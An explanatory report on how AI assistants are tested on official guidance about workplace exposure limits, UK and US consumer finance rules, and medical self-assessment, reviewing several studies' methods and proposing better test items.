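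An average score can hide a failure like this. If the scale ran from 1 to 4, nine perfect answers and one useless one would average 3.7, which is higher than ChatGPT scored on either standard. For exposure limits, it is more useful to report the share of answers with the right figure, unit and averaging time.

Roberts also noted that chatbots on remote servers seemed to do better than those running on the user's own computers. Employers may have to weigh this against privacy, because a question about exposure can include confidential measurements.

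### The Italian study

*ChatGPT-4 vs. Google Bard* (2025), a University of Pisa study, tested the two systems in August 2023 on 433 questions that occupational physicians had written from Legislative Decree 81/08, Italy's main law on health and safety at work. The researchers gave GPT-4 sections of the decree found by semantic search, while Bard, later renamed Gemini, could search the web. Physicians then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them.

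| Measure | GPT-4 with the decree | Bard with the web |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 3.67 | 3.14 |
| Mean completeness | 3.68 | 3.47 |
| Full marks for accuracy (%) | 33.4 | 19.2 |
| Partly or wholly incorrect content (%) | 15.8 | 28.7 |
| Reference to the wrong context (%) | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| No answer (%) | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The table doesn't show how much the legal text helped, because the systems used different models as well as different sources. In an earlier study with the same questions, GPT-3.5 did better with the decree than without it, so the researchers didn't test GPT-4 without it.

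Bard did better on two subjects, lifting loads by hand and physical hazards. Physical hazards include noise, vibration and radiation, for which workers often need a specific figure. The researchers suggest that Bard may have found threshold values online, but they call their explanations speculative. If they are right, the system with the official text lost its advantage on the questions most like those about exposure limits. Testers should therefore score questions about limits separately from questions about general duties, such as who must carry out a risk assessment.

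Restricting a model to official text also made little difference in a 2024 test on infection control. *A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models* reports that 98.9% of GPT-4's answers were acceptable when it was unrestricted and 97.9% when it was restricted to CDC statements. On healthcare workers' exposure to infection, the figures were 100% and 95.8%. So few answers were wrong that these differences may reflect only one or two questions.

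### What a safety exam measures

In *Responsible AI in Construction Safety*, Sammour, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 385 multiple-choice questions for three American safety certificates. The questions came from two non-public collections, with 55 questions on each of seven areas. GPT-4o averaged 84.6% and GPT-3.5 averaged 73.8%, both above the usual pass mark of about 60%. Both models did worst in science and mathematics, and in emergency response and fire prevention.

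A model can pass such an exam and still be unreliable on exposure limits. As in the pharmacy exam, it only has to pick the right answer from a list. The safety exams also cover many other subjects, including leadership and ethics. If ten of the 385 questions were about limits, a model could get all ten wrong and still score 97%.

To see how the models failed, the researchers examined 42 answers to the 21 questions with the lowest scores. They attributed 38% of the errors to missing knowledge, 31% to faulty reasoning, 24% to losing track of details and 7% to arithmetic. Some answers cited OSHA standards that don't exist. Another gave the correct NIOSH lifting index, a measure of the strain of a lifting task, but then stated that this result wasn't among the options. The mix of errors may differ on less difficult questions.

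When the researchers repeated questions, the models usually gave the same answer, even to questions they tended to get wrong. Asking twice is therefore a poor way to check an exposure limit. GPT-4o's score ranged from 81% to 89% depending on the wording of the instructions and the answer format. The second-best combination for GPT-4o was the worst for GPT-3.5, so a developer who changes models should test the instructions again.

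### Assistants for machine operators

In *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot*, Singh, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that answers from OSHA rules and guidance, NIOSH safety alerts and the manuals for three machines. They tested 24 set-ups, each combining one of six search methods, one of two small OpenAI models and either three or seven retrieved passages. Each set-up answered 60 questions about a robot arm that works alongside people, and a language model judged the answers against reference answers that experts had checked.

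Accuracy depended heavily on the search method. Averaged over the other settings, it ranged from 50% for a method that followed links between related passages to 77% for OpenAI's keyword and meaning searches. Supplying seven passages instead of three raised accuracy only from 67% to 68%. The best set-up, which used keyword search, answered 52 of the 60 questions correctly (86.7%). That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best of 24 set-ups using the same questions they scored it on.

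Eleven experts then compared answers from the top two set-ups on ten questions. They preferred the winner in 45 of 110 comparisons and the runner-up in 29, and called the rest ties. The researchers took this as support for the model judge. However, the experts chose the answer closer to the reference and didn't mark either one as right or wrong, so their choices provide little evidence about the 86.7%.

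The OSHA regulations in the collection cover machinery safety, such as shutting off power before repairs, forklifts and machine guards, but not the limits on noise or airborne chemicals. Describing the assistant as "grounded in OSHA text" is therefore too vague, because someone who reads that might reasonably ask it about solvent vapour. A tester should include a few such questions and check that the assistant says its documents don't cover them.

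A follow-up, *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026), tested newer small models on 162 questions about all three machines. This time the models received only the manuals, either in full or as retrieved passages.

| Text supplied | GPT-5.4 mini, correct (%) | GPT-5.4 nano, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three manuals in full | 75.9 | 70.4 |
| Passages from a search by meaning | 67.3 | 63.6 |
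| Passages from a keyword search | 62.3 | 59.3 |

Supplying the full manuals gave the best results but cost 26 times as much per question as the search by meaning. The models Xiong and colleagues tested did better when given the right passage than when given a whole drug label, but a real search can miss that passage.

Even with every manual, GPT-5.4 mini failed on 39 of the 162 questions. Some of these failures may have occurred because a few reference answers may rest on regulations that the model no longer had. Keyword search did best in the first test but worst in the second. The questions, documents and models had all changed between the tests, so a builder should repeat the comparison on their own documents instead of adopting the method that did best in either test.

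### Which fields fail in safety data sheets

In a safety data sheet, a supplier describes a chemical product's ingredients, hazards, first aid and exposure limits. The sheet has 16 standard sections. An assistant may need it to find out what is in a can of paint thinner before looking up any legal limit.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (Grill, Bayer and Berlinger, 2026) tested how accurately four models could copy up to 235 fields from each sheet. In one version of the test, software first converted the PDF to text and kept its headings and lists. In the other, the model received the PDF or pictures of its pages. The table shows average accuracy over three kinds of instructions.

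| Model | Text (%) | PDF or images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69 | Not tested |

The highest single result was 84%, from Gemini when it was given text and told to reason step by step. In that test, it missed 14% of the values on the sheets and filled in 11% of the fields that should have been empty. Neither rate shows how often it put a wrong number in the right field, which is the most worrying error for an exposure limit.

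The paper reports more than 50,000 extracted fields, but these come from running 21 set-ups on the same ten sheets. Ten sheets can't represent the variety of suppliers' layouts, and all four models are now old. The paper also doesn't break the results down by field.

In an earlier study, *Implementing generative pretrained transformer models for text recognition tasks*, Pekel, Kalkman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract nine items from 462 sheets and compared the results with records people made by hand.

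| Field | Match with the manual record (%) |
|---|---|
| Release date | 74 |
| Physical state | 80 |
| Company name | 81 |
| Version number | 83 |
| Product name | 84 |
| CAS number (a chemical's standard identifier) | 87 |
| Hazard statements | 89 |
| Ingredients | 90 |
| Signal word ("Danger" or "Warning") | 94 |

The software did worst on dates, partly because it read each PDF line by line, and a sheet may print the date below its heading. Converting a PDF to text therefore works best when it preserves the layout. Some mismatches may be errors in the manual records, since Pekel and colleagues cite another study in which people copying these sheets got 5% to 10% of entries wrong.

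The consequences of an error depend on the field. A misspelt company name is a nuisance, but a wrong release date can make an outdated safety data sheet look current, and a wrong CAS number can lead a reader to the exposure limit for a different chemical. A missing ingredient matters most when a worker breathes several solvents at once. Neither study gives a separate score for exposure limits.

### Two readings within their limits

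Suppose the air in an American workshop covered by federal rules averages 120 ppm of toluene and 50 ppm of xylene, both common paint solvents, over an eight-hour shift. The manager asks an assistant whether the air is within OSHA's limits.

OSHA's *TABLE Z-1 Limits for Air Contaminants* sets a limit of 100 ppm for xylene. Its row for toluene has no limit, only a "(2)" in the column for milligrams per cubic metre. The "(2)" is a footnote marker pointing to another table, but a model could easily report it as a limit of 2 mg/m³. The actual limit, in OSHA's *TABLE Z-2*, is an eight-hour average of 200 ppm. Exposure may exceed 300 ppm only once in a shift, for up to ten minutes, and may never exceed 500 ppm.

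An assistant that handles the footnote correctly might reply, "Yes. The limit for toluene is 200 ppm and yours is 120. The limit for xylene is 100 ppm and yours is 50." Both limits are correct, but the workshop is breaking the law.

For a mixture of air contaminants, the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires the employer to calculate a combined exposure. The employer divides each chemical's concentration, C, by its limit, L, and adds the results:

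E = C1/L1 + C2/L2 + ...

The total must not exceed 1. In the workshop,

E = 120/200 + 50/100 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

A good reply would be: "No. Each solvent is below its own limit, but OSHA also limits the combination. Your total is 1.1 and the maximum is 1. With xylene at 50 ppm, toluene would have to drop to 100 ppm." In California the reply would be simpler, because OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits* lists the state's limit for toluene as 10 ppm.

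The dangerous reply could score well in a careless test that checks each claim separately, because its four figures are correct and only the word "yes" is false. The reference answer must therefore include the combined total as a required fact.

A search can also cause this error. The question mentions toluene and xylene, so the search finds their rows in the two tables, but it may miss the paragraph about mixtures, which mentions neither solvent. A builder can give the assistant that paragraph whenever a question mentions two or more airborne chemicals, and use ordinary software to calculate the sum.

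The total will be too low if the assistant leaves out an ingredient. Suppose a thinner gives off 90 ppm of toluene, 40 ppm of xylene and 25 ppm of ethyl benzene, which, like xylene, has a limit of 100 ppm. The total is 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.25 = 1.10, which is over the limit of 1. If the assistant misses ethyl benzene on the safety data sheet, it gets 0.85 and wrongly concludes that the exposure is within the limit.

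Adding each chemical's exposure as a fraction of its limit makes sense for toluene and xylene because both affect the nervous system. In its technical manual, OSHA tells inspectors to find out whether the chemicals present have additive or synergistic effects. Chemicals with synergistic effects do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, so even a total below 1 may not be safe. An assistant should say that the sum assumes additive effects, and it shouldn't add unrelated hazards.

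### Do models warn about combinations?

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) is the closest published test of this problem. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, received sensor readings and a limit for each reading. In 20 scenarios, a single reading was over its limit, and the models compared the numbers correctly 97.5% to 100% of the time. In another 20, several readings were high but each was below its limit. Iqbal reports that the models typically listed each reading as within the safe range and concluded that the environment was safe. The models had the individual limits but not the mixture rule, so the test shows that they seldom raised the combined effect of the readings unprompted.

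The scores are hard to trust. The models scored between 0% and 21% on whether precautions were necessary in the combined scenarios. But they scored only 2% to 24% on the same question when one reading was plainly over its limit, because an answer had to give both the verdict and the reason to earn credit. DeepSeek scored 59% for recommending the right actions in the combined scenarios, which doesn't fit well with the claim that warnings were rare or absent.

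The benchmark also uses the wrong limits for a test of OSHA's rule. In one scenario, it treats carbon monoxide at 56 ppm as acceptable because it sets the limit at 70 ppm. OSHA's eight-hour limit is 50 ppm, so a full shift at 56 ppm would be illegal regardless of the other exposures. Other limits come from guidelines on indoor air and public health, but OSHA's formula uses only OSHA's limits. Some scenarios also combine chemicals with heat, noise or vibration, which the formula doesn't cover.

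A better test would take every limit from the regulation and include both mixtures that comply and mixtures that don't. The items below are based on eight-hour averages and federal rules, with no other contaminants present unless the question mentions one.

| What the item tests | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Following a footnote | What is OSHA's eight-hour limit for toluene? | 200 ppm |
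| A mixture over the limit | Toluene is at 120 ppm and xylene at 50. Is that legal? | No. The total is 1.1 |
| A mixture within the limit | Toluene is at 80 ppm and xylene at 50. Is that legal? | Yes, if short peaks also stay within the rules. The total is 0.9 |
| A short peak | Toluene averaged 150 ppm but stayed at 350 for 15 minutes. Is that legal? | No. It may exceed 300 ppm for at most ten minutes |
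| A missing measurement | Toluene is at 90 ppm and xylene at 40. The thinner also contains ethyl benzene, which we didn't measure. Are we within the limit? | The readings can't settle it. The total is already 0.85, so more than 15 ppm of ethyl benzene would break the limit |

The third item identifies assistants that warn about every mixture. If an assistant fails the second item, the tester can repeat it with the mixture paragraph supplied to see whether the search caused the failure.

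## Testing answers about money, tax and consumer rights

Several groups have recently tested assistants on consumer finance. Their headline figures range from 71% for the best tool in one test to 12% for the hardest questions in another, partly because the testers counted different things.

### What the Which? scores measure

In September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions. The other five tools answered all 40, which made 228 answers in total. Experts, including staff from the Which? money and legal helplines, marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility includes clear warnings, such as advice to see a professional.

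In 2026, Which? tested the free versions of five tools on 15 personal finance questions chosen from search trends. The table shows the results of both tests as percentages.

| Tool | Overall, 40 questions (2025) | Overall, 15 money questions (2026) | Accuracy (2026) | Ethical responsibility (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 | 58 | 47 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 | 61 | 60 |
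| Gemini | 69 | 68 | 67 | 69 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 | 66 | 60 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 | 58 | 54 |
| Meta AI | 55 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The overall scores combine marks for several criteria, so 71% doesn't mean Perplexity answered 71% of the questions correctly. The 2026 test had five criteria, each worth 20 marks. An answer with a badly wrong figure might get 6 marks for accuracy and 17 for each of the other four criteria, for a total of 74, which is higher than any tool's average.

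The accuracy column doesn't show the share of correct answers either. Gemini's 67% could come from ten perfect answers and five worthless ones, or from 15 answers that were each partly wrong. A saver would be much safer with a tool that made a small mistake in every answer than with one that gave five worthless answers.

Perplexity came first in 2025 and tied for last in 2026, but both the questions and the tools had changed. Each of the 15 questions contributes up to 6.7 points to the average, so a difference of little more than one question could account for the whole gap between first and last place. Gemini beat AI Overviews on money questions in both years, although Google makes both products. A tester should therefore record the exact product as well as the company.

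The experts' marks also reflect their own views on good advice. Gemini suggested withholding money from a builder who does a bad job, and Which? objected because this can stall the dispute or put the customer in breach of contract. The objection is sensible, but another adviser might disagree with it, and a test based on official text would probably not include the question.

The tools did best in 2026 on questions whose answers are easy to find online, such as how equity release (borrowing against a home's value) works and how much the state pension is worth. They were also fairly good at asking for missing facts. When the researchers asked how large a mortgage they could get, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about both salary and deposit, while the two Google tools at first asked only about salary.

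Google objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample. OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with web search switched on. Josh Wilson, who ran the test, told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that even if only one user in 10 or 20 gets such answers, the scope for harm is enormous. He is right that one bad answer shows that a fault exists. But asking a question once can't show whether the fault affects one user in 20 or one in two, which a builder needs to know before deciding what to fix.

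### The £25,000 ISA question

The 2025 test included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording in each of its four subject areas. The one on money was about investing a "£25k annual ISA allowance", which was £5,000 more than the real allowance, and ChatGPT and Copilot failed to correct the figure. According to Laughlin in *Can you trust AI?*, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity did correct it, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the remaining £5,000. Meta AI therefore gave a better answer than ChatGPT or Copilot on this question, despite having the lowest overall score.

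A saver who follows the uncorrected advice pays in £5,000 too much, and the provider may not notice. HMRC's guidance for providers, *Manage ISA subscriptions for your investors*, doesn't require them to find out how much a saver has paid into ISAs elsewhere. Savers can also easily exceed the allowance by accident. In *Exceeding ISA Allowance*, a post on HMRC's forum, a saver describes putting £20,000 into one ISA and then sending £5,000 to a second provider for an ordinary investment account. The second provider's system automatically put the money into an ISA.

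What the saver should do depends on when they discover the mistake. In replies on the same forum, HMRC (2023) tells savers who paid in the excess during the current tax year to ask their provider to remove it. It tells those who paid it in during an earlier year not to try to correct it, and says HMRC will write to them if appropriate. An answer that gives only one of these instructions will be wrong for some savers.

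If a provider can repair an ISA, the valid part usually keeps its tax benefits; if not, the whole account loses its tax-free status. Under *Repair of certain incompatible account and excess subscriptions*, part of the ISA regulations, an account is eligible for repair if it is invalid only because the saver exceeded the overall limit. The insurer Royal London explains in *Repairing or voiding an ISA* that income on the invalid part may be taxable, and that removing investments can lead to capital gains tax.

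The cost is often small. Suppose the extra £5,000 earns 4% interest over a year, or £200. A basic-rate taxpayer with no other savings interest would owe no tax, because their first £1,000 of interest is tax-free. A higher-rate taxpayer who had already used up their £500 allowance for interest would owe 40% of the £200, or £80.

A good answer in December 2026 would be: "The ISA allowance is £20,000 this tax year, not £25,000, and it covers all your adult ISAs together. You could keep the other £5,000 in an ordinary savings account until the new tax year starts on 6 April. If you've already paid in more than £20,000 since 6 April, you can ask your provider to remove the excess. If you overpaid in an earlier tax year, it's best to leave it alone and wait for HMRC to contact you."

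### The cut that the government dropped

The £20,000 ISA allowance still applies. GOV.UK's page *Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs)* says that savers can put it all in one account or split it, for example with £15,000 in cash, £2,000 in stocks and shares and £3,000 in peer-to-peer loans.

Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, scrapped the planned £12,000 cash ISA limit for savers under 65. The government had already made the regulations for the cut. According to Financial News' *HMRC drops under-65 cash Isa cut* (2026), it will revoke them from 6 April 2027, the day the lower limit was due to start. If a 40-year-old asks in May 2027 how much she can put into a cash ISA, an assistant should therefore answer "£20,000", unless the rules change again.

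An assistant that searches the web can easily find the wrong figure:

- HMRC announced the £12,000 limit to providers in *Tax-free savings newsletter 19* (2025).
- A government factsheet, *ISA reform 2027 anti-circumvention rules factsheet*, gave the limit as settled in June 2026.
- IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Backs Cut to Under-65 Cash ISA Limit to £12,000* (2026) appeared the day before the Budget.
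- A version of LITRG's *Individual savings accounts (ISAs)* from July 2026 gave the starting date as April 2026, a year too early. An assistant relying on it would have told savers that summer that the lower limit already applied.

A builder can list planned changes, mark each one as a proposal, a law not yet in force or a law in force, and check the list after every Budget. Preferring official or recent pages wouldn't have solved the problem, because two of these four pages are official and the IBTimes article was only a day old when the plan changed.

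The reversal also affects old test results. In its 2026 test, Which? praised Copilot's clear answer on how many ISAs a person can pay into, but that answer mentioned the "upcoming cut" and would now mislead savers. Thomas explains in *Stocks and shares Isa cash interest tax cancelled in Autumn Budget 2026* that the government also cancelled a planned charge on interest from cash held in stocks and shares ISAs, so a test item about that charge is out of date too.

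### Saturn's 57%

In September 2026, the British financial technology company Saturn published a much larger test, *Artificial Authority*. Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of 10,890 answers. The detailed results below come from Randall (2026), *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. The averages leave out one retired model.

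| Models and questions | Failed answers (%) |
|---|---|
| All 17 models, all questions | 57 |
| Free models | 63 |
| Paid models | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst free model) | 82 |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (best free model) | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (best overall) | 39 |
| All 17 models, easiest questions | 46 |
| All 17 models, hard questions | 88 |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, hard questions | 67 |

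The hard questions had several parts and involved precise figures and tax rules that affect one another. Some models failed 99% of them, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Saturn's 57% failure figure therefore includes incomplete answers as well as false ones, a distinction missing from Professional Adviser's headline. Randall gives the share of failures that fall into each of four types. Multiplying a type's share by 0.57 gives its share of all answers, if each failed answer belongs to only one type.

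| Type of failure | Share of failures (%) | Share of all answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1 | 21.1 |
| Made-up rule | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Out-of-date rule | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| All other types | 36.1 | 20.6 |

Incomplete answers make up more than half of the failures. If Saturn had passed those that were "incomplete in some other way", the failure rate would have been about 36%. If it had also passed those that lacked a figure, limit or deadline, the rate would have been about 25%. Passing the second group would be too generous, because leaving out a deadline can do as much harm as getting it wrong. But a missing general warning may make no difference to a reader who only wants to know the size of an allowance. It would be more useful to report separate rates for false statements, omissions that change what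 the person should do, and minor gaps.

Part of the drop on hard questions may come from their longer lists of required elements, as with the strict scores in the EU AI Act test. A model that got each element right 87% of the time, independently, would pass 0.87⁴ = 57% of questions with four elements but only 0.87¹⁵ = 12% of those with 15. Saturn's pass rates were 54% for the easiest questions and 12% for the hard ones. Models probably make more mistakes per element on hard questions, but we can't tell how many more from the pass rates alone.

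The strict rule may also be why the models failed 46% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. A general question such as "How should I start saving?" has many reasonable answers, so the result depends heavily on which points the tester requires. In the 2026 Which? test, the tools answered simple questions well.

The 57% also gives every model equal weight, however many people use it. The figures of 63% for free models and 49% for paid ones are consistent with a group of ten free and seven paid models, since (10 × 63 + 7 × 49) / 17 = 57.2. Adding another weak free model would raise the overall figure even if hardly anyone used that model.

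Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, more than 750 of them according to Randall. Saturn benefits if people conclude that general chatbots are unreliable and that advisers need specialised tools. The results may still be right, and it is plausible that free models do worse than paid ones. But Saturn also decided what each answer had to include, and small changes to those requirements could change the headline figure by many percentage points. An independent adviser should mark a sample of the answers before anyone relies on the 57%.

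金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese finance site's account of a Financial Times report, describes two serious mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly explained a pension tax rule in a way that could have cost someone £17,500. In another answer, a model made up a rule that people with student loans can stop repaying them if they move abroad. British borrowers overseas still have to repay once they earn enough.

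### The deadline on a US debt notice

American consumers also receive notices with deadlines that an assistant could get wrong. When a debt collector first contacts someone, federal law generally requires it to send a validation notice, which sets out the debt and how to dispute it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's debt-collection rule, Regulation F, gives the person 30 days from receiving the notice to dispute the debt. The collector may assume the notice arrived five days after it was sent, not counting weekends and federal holidays.

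Suppose a collector posts a notice on Monday 5 October 2026. The five days are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 13 October, because the 10th and 11th are a weekend and the 12th is Columbus Day. The collector can therefore assume the notice arrived on 13 October, so the period ends 30 days later, on 12 November. An assistant that counted 30 days from the posting date would give the deadline as 4 November. Someone who asked on 6 November might give up with six days left.

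This mistake would be easy to make, because the 90 days on an IRS notice of deficiency do run from the date of mailing. The debt collector has to print the end date on the validation notice. An assistant that can see the notice should give that date instead of calculating one, and an assistant that can't should ask the user for it.

A complete answer needs more than the date. If the person disputes the debt in writing by the deadline, the collector must stop collecting the disputed amount until it sends verification of the debt or a copy of a court judgment. A phone call doesn't give the same protection. A good answer might be: "Send the collector a written dispute by 12 November, the date on your notice, and keep a copy. It must then stop collecting until it sends you proof of the debt. If you've also received court papers, you need to answer them separately, by the court's own deadline."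 If the person has missed the date, the assistant should add that a court can't treat their silence as an admission that they owe the money.

A tester can write at least three test questions from this notice: one about the deadline, one from a person who plans to dispute the debt by phone, and one from a person who has also received a summons. An assistant could answer the first correctly and still leave the people asking the other two unprotected.

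The British tests don't show how assistants would do on such items. Money, a US personal-finance site, had its editors grade two models from 2025 on retirement, housing, credit, investing and current events. Gemini 2.5 Pro got a B+ and OpenAI's o3 got a B−. The editors didn't grade debt-collection notices or tax returns separately.

TaxCalcBench (2025), a benchmark from the tax-software company Column Tax, gave models all the information they needed to calculate simplified US federal tax returns. Even the best model got fewer than a third of the returns right. The models misused tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged eligibility for tax breaks. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. Ordinary tax software can handle the tables and arithmetic, but an assistant would still have to ask the right questions about eligibility. The benchmark did not test this because it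 supplied the facts.

### Comparing the errors

The examples in this table come from the two Which? tests.

| Error | Example | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated figure | Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that ended in October 2024 | An unexpected tax bill |
| Wrong nation | ChatGPT and Gemini said that travel insurers look at the past 60 to 180 days of a person's medical history | A rejected insurance claim |
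| Omitted condition | AI Overviews and Meta AI said customers could leave a slow broadband contract without penalty, but this applies only if the provider has signed a voluntary code | A fee for leaving early |
| Accepted premise | ChatGPT and Copilot advised on investing a £25,000 ISA allowance | Tax on the excess, and the trouble of correcting it |
| Commercial link | ChatGPT and Perplexity listed paid tax-refund companies beside HMRC's free service | A fee for something the person could do for nothing |

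The cost of an outdated figure is often easy to calculate. For higher-rate taxpayers, the capital gains tax rate on shares rose from 20% to 24% in October 2024. Someone who applied the old rate to a taxable gain of £10,000 would have set aside £2,000 for a bill of £2,400. Contacts can also be outdated. ChatGPT sent a person with a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists.

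AI assistants often answer for the wrong country when the user doesn't name one. The researchers deliberately left the country out of the travel insurance question. UK insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so someone who followed the American answer could fail to declare an illness. The Australian consumer group CHOICE had already reported the problem in *Can you rely on AI for money advice?* (2024), which found that ChatGPT and Meta AI referred Australians who couldn't pay their mortgage to services in the United States.

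Naming the country doesn't always help in Britain. Laughlin found that the tools often overlooked differences between the UK's nations, particularly on legal questions. For example, a £7,000 claim against a builder is within the £10,000 small claims limit in England and Wales, but exceeds the £5,000 limit for the similar procedure in Scotland.

AI assistants seem to omit conditions far more often than they give outdated rules. In Saturn's test, answers that lacked a required figure, limit or deadline were eight times as common as answers with an out-of-date rule. Omissions can also make an answer false. All the tools in the 2025 Which? test suggested that passengers get compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight only if the airline is at fault. But an airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and may still owe compensation if it could reasonably have got the passenger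 there on time. A passenger who didn't know this might accept the airline's first refusal.

Testers can see whether an AI tool accepts false premises only by planting mistakes in their questions. Two of the five tools that Laughlin describes missed the ISA mistake. That is a higher rate than Szelestey and colleagues found for basic finance questions, but one question is too few for a proper comparison. The ISA question also asked for investment advice, so the tools may have answered that request without checking the figure.

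Commercial links need a separate check because they can lead people to lose money even when every statement in the answer is true. Both tools did show HMRC's free service, but someone who clicked on a link to a refund company instead could lose part of their refund, such as £120 of a £400 refund if the company took 30%. Which? has also heard of such companies submitting fraudulent or deliberately incomplete claims. In the 2026 test, Copilot answered a question about selling a home quickly with a sponsored link to a company that buys houses for cash, often for less than the market price.

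Search engines have long shown advertisements for paid alternatives to free official services, but when an assistant includes one in its answer, it may look like a recommendation. Where a free official service exists, a builder can have the assistant link only to that service. A tester can then count how many answers include a paid alternative, including answers whose text is scored as fully correct.

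## Checking what people do with the answers and who is responsible

Nearly all the tests described so far grade what the assistant writes. Whether anyone is harmed also depends on what users do, and users leave out facts, misread replies and skip the linked source. An assistant could pass every test question on Tax-Free Childcare and still fail a parent who doesn't mention her savings interest, or who stops reading after the word "Yes". Testers have to watch people use the assistant to find such failures.

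### Models alone and people using them

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each. The choices ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

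Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose an action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Three groups each used a different chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

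| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone (%) | Named one while talking to a participant (%) | Chose the right action, alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. In every chatbot group, at most 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and at most 44.2% gave the right action. The control group gave the right action as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users' responses named one, about 47% of the control group's did.

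On average, a model given the whole scenario named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases. In conversation with a participant, it did so in about 69, and the participant's final answer included one in at most 35. As a rough guide, then, more information was lost after a correct suggestion had appeared on the screen than before.

The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were on the list, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

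The result for actions reflects less badly on the users. The models alone were right only 56% of the time, so a participant who followed their advice exactly would still often have been wrong. Participants who used a chatbot also weren't significantly worse at choosing an action than the control group.

### How the conversations went wrong

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and nine of those participants never mentioned any further symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which steered the chatbot towards one explanation.

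The chatbots made their own mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a chatbot recommended part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK.

One participant justified a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Others noticed an error and steered the conversation away from it. Ordinary users can therefore sometimes correct a chatbot, but developers can't rely on them to do so.

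The trial has limits. The participants had no symptoms and received £2.25 each, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it less well. The scenarios covered common conditions. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three chatbots. A model that asks better questions could recover some of the missing facts.

However, a better model may not close the gap. Even the physicians in the NOHARM team's study left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions, and members of the public have less knowledge to recognise which suggestion matters.

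### Why exams and simulated users don't replace a trial

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so testers look for substitutes. Bean and colleagues tried two. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions from MedQA about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

They then had a language model play the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. They were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten runs or in none. Their success at choosing actions was only weakly related to people's, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated. A simulated user can still help a builder find crashes or missing questions,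 but its success rate is a poor predictor of the public's.

### A trial for official guidance

Questions about official guidance are often simpler than medical scenarios. To tell someone how long they may work at 95 dBA, an assistant needs to know little more than the country and the noise levels during the rest of the shift. But answers about benefits, tax and medicines can depend on facts the asker doesn't know are relevant.

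Suppose a tester gives each participant a card describing a parent with a salary of £99,000 and £1,500 of savings interest, and asks them to find out whether she can keep getting Tax-Free Childcare. She can't, because her income comes to £100,500. The tester records three things:

1. whether the interest came up, because the participant mentioned it or the assistant asked
2. whether the reply gave the £100,000 limit and explained that interest counts towards it
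3. whether the participant concluded that she would lose the top-up.

If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the one before it has succeeded, about 51% of participants complete all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A test of answers alone would measure only the second step, giving a success rate of 80%. The record also shows what to fix. Failures at the first step call for a clarifying question, and failures at the third call for a clearer opening sentence.

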